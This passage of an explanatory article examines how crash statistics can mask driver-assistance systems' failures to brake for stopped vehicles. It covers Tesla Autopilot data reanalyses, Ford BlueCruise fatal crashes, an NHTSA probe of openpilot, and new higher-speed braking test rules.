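More miles give a more precise average crash rate, but that rate can stay low even if the software fails most of the time in one situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars on Autopilot come upon a stationary vehicle blocking their lane once per million miles. The software brakes for 20 percent of these vehicles, and an attentive driver brakes for 95 percent of the rest. Without Autopilot, the same cars have 50 crashes per 100 million miles.

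| Per 100 million miles on Autopilot | Weak software, attentive drivers | Perfect braking for blocked lanes | Weak software, less attentive drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked lanes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Software does not brake | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Driver does not brake either | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| Crashes of all other kinds | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total crashes | 24 | 20 | 40 |

With attentive drivers, the cars crash half as often on Autopilot as without it, even though the software misses four out of five blocked lanes. Perfect software would reduce the total over 100 million miles only from 24 crashes to 20. The difference between those totals would vary by about 7 by chance, so crash counts over that distance could not reliably distinguish the existing software from perfect software.

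If drivers become less attentive and catch 75 percent of Autopilot's misses instead of 95 percent, crashes into blocked lanes rise fivefold. Total crashes are still below 50, so the company could truthfully report that its cars crash less on Autopilot even though more of them hit fire trucks.

A person testing the car is even less likely to notice the problem. At one blocked lane per million miles, a tester who drives 100,000 miles has a 90 percent chance of never encountering one.

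The useful figure is the failure rate per encounter, which is 80 out of 100 in this example. Engineers can measure it by staging the scene repeatedly on a track. They can also search fleet data, which is an advantage for Tesla because 130 million miles would contain about 130 blocked lanes at this invented frequency. But the search cannot rely on the software's own detections. The car at Williston logged no sign of the truck, so a search for detected trucks would have missed it. It would be better to search for moments when a driver brakes hard for something the software did not register.

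### The 40 percent claim

In January 2017 NHTSA calculated that crashes with airbag deployments had fallen by almost 40 percent per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. This seemed to give Autopilot much stronger statistical support. Musk repeated the figure that day, and Bloomberg called Autopilot "vindicated" in a headline. NHTSA did not publish the crash counts or mileage it used to calculate the figure.

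The analysis counted all miles before and after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot. Even a correct result would not have shown how safe the cars were while Autopilot was in use.

Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data analysis company, requested the figures and sued when NHTSA did not supply them. NHTSA had judged that releasing them would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". The government released them in November 2018, after 641 days, and the company published its reanalysis in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

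The main problem was missing mileage data. NHTSA needed each car's odometer reading from when the car received Autosteer, but for most cars that reading was either missing or known only to fall between two other readings. The agency treated many of the missing miles as if they had not been driven.

| Mileage record | Cars | Airbag crashes and miles before Autosteer | Airbag crashes and miles after |
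|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Gap between the last reading before and the first reading after | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| No reading before, but one after | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| Neither reading; NHTSA assumed Autosteer from new | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million | 192 in 235.9 million |

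The totals show 1.33 airbag crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.81 after, a drop of 39 percent. But the "before" rate includes 18 crashes in cars for which NHTSA counted no miles. Without those crashes, the drop is 22 percent.

The 8,881 cars with a gap in their mileage records drove about 59 million miles between the two readings, more than twice the "before" mileage that NHTSA counted for them. Their crash rate fell by 77 percent if Tesla installed Autosteer at the start of every gap, but rose by 61 percent if Tesla installed it at the end.

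In the cars with complete records, the rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21. This figure is not a reliable replacement for the headline number, because these cars made up only 13 percent of the total and may not have been typical. Even if they were typical, allowing for chance, the plausible increase ranges from 4 percent to more than 100 percent.

Quality Control Systems Corp. had doubts about the data. In its model, cars driven farther were less likely to have an airbag crash, the opposite of what one would expect, which may mean the data were inaccurate. The data also left out cars wrecked before they could receive Autosteer, which would make the period before Autosteer look safer than it was.

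Some of the early mileage was also driven before Tesla enabled forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, so those features could have caused any real improvement. The data therefore don't show whether Autosteer reduced crashes or increased them. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its assessment "cursory". A better study would have compared the cars with others of the same model and age that never got Autopilot.

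Insurance data from the Highway Loss Data Institute, which the reanalysis cites, suggest a smaller benefit. Enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13 percent fewer collision claims but no statistically significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

### Tesla's published crash rates

On the figures Tesla cited in defense of Autopilot, one crash per 4.85 million miles with the system and one per 1.40 million without it, its cars crashed about three and a half times as often without Autopilot. The mix of roads could account for most of that difference. Suppose Autopilot had no effect on safety, and that Teslas crashed once per 5 million miles on freeways and once per million miles elsewhere. If 95 percent of Autopilot miles but only 30 percent of other miles were on freeways, the published rates would be:

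| | Share of miles on freeways | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| With Autopilot | 95 percent | 4.2 million |
| Without Autopilot | 30 percent | 1.3 million |

With these invented numbers, a system that does nothing for safety still produces a gap close to Tesla's. The real gap may have a different cause, but checking that would require Tesla to publish the rates by road type.

Drivers also choose when to use Autopilot, and many will turn it off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks. Crashes in those conditions then count as manual-driving crashes. When the software misses a stopped car and the driver brakes in time, Tesla records the miles as Autopilot driving without a crash.

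The IIHS tried a fairer comparison, described by the NTSB, between Nissan Rogues and BMWs with Level 2 systems and the same or similar cars with only crash avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking (AEB). After allowing for other differences, such as headlight quality, the IIHS found no lower crash rate in the cars with Level 2 and concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. The study did not include Teslas, so it is indirect evidence about Autopilot, but it suggests that AEB may account for some of the safety benefit that carmakers attribute to automatic steering.

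### Complaints about false braking

Tesla also had a reason not to make its cars brake more readily. On February 16, 2022, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA had 354 complaints but no reported crashes or injuries, according to its opening notice (2022). By May 4, complaints had reached 758, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla (2022).

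NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 reports and gives the closing date as June 29, 2026. Owners had described cars suddenly slowing at higher speeds with the system engaged and no vehicle or obstacle ahead in the lane. NHTSA closed the case partly because of a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers".

Many of these cars had no radar, so removing it did not eliminate false braking. The complaint counts can't show whether the problem became more or less common.

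Drivers notice whenever the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and some complain. But when a driver brakes for a parked truck before the software does, nobody learns whether the software would have missed it. A company that tunes its software in response to complaints will therefore tend to make the car brake less readily, even if missed obstacles do far more harm.

NHTSA's conclusion suggests that these false stops rarely hurt anyone, which is an argument for a lower braking threshold. But the argument may not apply to full emergency braking, which is more likely than a brief slowdown to cause a rear-end crash.

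### Ford's BlueCruise

Ford explicitly chose to have its system ignore some stopped vehicles at high speed rather than risk braking for false detections. Its BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain freeways. According to the NTSB, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow above 65 mph for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. NHTSA (2025) puts the cutoff at 62 mph. Ford told the investigators that its sensors could mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles at long range, and that it wanted to avoid sudden braking in traffic. The owner's manual did not mention the cutoff.

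Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has no such cutoff for vehicles, but it needs a high level of confidence from the radar and camera combined. Ford did not expect AEB systems of that generation to reach that level for a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved these conditions. On February 24, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise was traveling at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone on Interstate 10 in San Antonio when it hit a Honda stopped in the center lane, killing the Honda's driver. Moments earlier, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the Honda. On March 3, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. There too, a car ahead had just swerved out of the way. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

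The Philadelphia car recorded more data. Its combined radar and camera system detected the nearer stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 42 feet, but the confidence level of the detection was too low to trigger braking. The camera alone detected no threat. The system requested a warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. As at Culver City, the software had to identify a stationary vehicle soon after another vehicle had moved aside.

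Critics had wanted Tesla to use a camera aimed at the driver, but such a camera also needs software rules that drivers can't satisfy with a glance. BlueCruise already had the camera, and it counted drivers as distracted after they looked away for five continuous seconds, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. The San Antonio driver was distracted by the center screen and looked up only briefly. The camera also could not distinguish watching the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

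The NTSB blamed both crashes on distraction and overreliance on automation, and the Philadelphia crash also on the driver's alcohol use. For San Antonio, it also listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor. It had not cited such a limitation in the probable cause for Williston or Culver City. Ford replied that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. This is consistent with the NTSB's account, because the cruise control was working as designed.

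NHTSA upgraded its own investigation to an engineering analysis in January 2025. Across 2.5 million Fords with some form of Level 2 system, it identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. Six of the crashes, including the two fatal ones, were frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects in the lane. Many owners who had not crashed described having to brake hard because the cruise control had not slowed for a vehicle ahead. So ordinary driving does produce some evidence of the problem, if drivers report near misses and somebody reads the reports. NHTSA still had three BlueCruise investigations pending when the NTSB announced its findings in March 2026, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

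Ford drivers had also covered more than 1 billion hands-free miles by the fall of 2026, Dnistran reported in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. If the three deaths from 2024 were the only ones, the rate would be 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.9. Even the top of that range is below the US average for all roads. The comparison favors BlueCruise, because freeways are safer than other roads and Ford may not know of every death. Still, BlueCruise is a real case of the pattern in the invented example, a low average death rate in a car whose cruise control does not respond to stopped vehicles at freeway speed.

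Crash reports can't show whether Ford or Tesla has the bigger problem, because Ford had no equivalent of Tesla's automatic crash reporting. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports with NHTSA and Ford filed 35. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when the NTSB asked about it a month after it happened. The NTSB concluded that crashes with Level 2 systems are probably underreported.

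### Five crashes with openpilot

Openpilot, a third system, has had similar crashes. It is open-source driving software that runs on devices from the startup comma.ai, which owners install in their cars. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on September 21, 2026, covering an estimated 30,000 devices. In all five crashes, a car hit a stopped or slow vehicle in its own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four of the crashes injured 11 others.

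NHTSA had confirmed by then that the comma system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", but had not said this was true of all five. Its early view was that openpilot might not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. One of the fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026, when a Toyota RAV4 with a comma device hit a stopped first-responder vehicle on a highway. Comma.ai reported that the device appeared to have been running third-party software, which makes it harder to judge the company's own version from this crash.

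NHTSA quoted comma.ai's advertising, which promised software that could drive "for hours without intervention", while the company required drivers in its fine print to stay alert. Critics found a similar gap between Tesla's advertising and its instructions.

These cases suggest that difficulty detecting stopped vehicles is not unique to Tesla's sensors or software. They do not contradict NHTSA's finding that Tesla's driver monitoring was weak by industry standards. Companies with the same detection problem can still differ in how often their drivers are ready to respond when it occurs, but nobody can measure that difference without comparable mileage data.

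### Braking tests at higher speeds

Test speeds have begun to rise. In April 2025 the IIHS published a new protocol that raised its top test speed from 25 to 43 mph. Euro NCAP's 2024 protocols include a cut-out test at up to 56 mph, in which the car ahead changes lanes and reveals another vehicle, but that vehicle is moving and should be much easier for radar to track than a parked fire truck. The 2022 Mach-E had done well in the older tests from all three organizations.

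The federal AEB rule of 2024 would go considerably further, according to the NTSB. Cars would have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, day and night. From 62 to 90 mph, AEB would have to activate, but the rule sets no minimum reduction in speed.

Braking too late to prevent a crash can still save lives. For a crash like the one in San Antonio, the NTSB calculated that a car braking at 1 g has to start about 146 feet away to stop from 62 mph. If it began braking at that same distance from 74 mph, it would hit the stopped car at about 39 mph. The board cited research that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent for a 74 mph impact and less than 1 percent for a 39 mph impact.

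The rule also shows that a regulator now considers it achievable for cars to brake for stopped vehicles at highway speed. NHTSA's research in 2020 had already indicated that tests at higher speeds were practical. But no car has to meet the rule yet. Its vehicle tests, like the older ones, use only the three rear-end situations, so a car could pass all of them and still fail to brake for a trailer crossing the highway.
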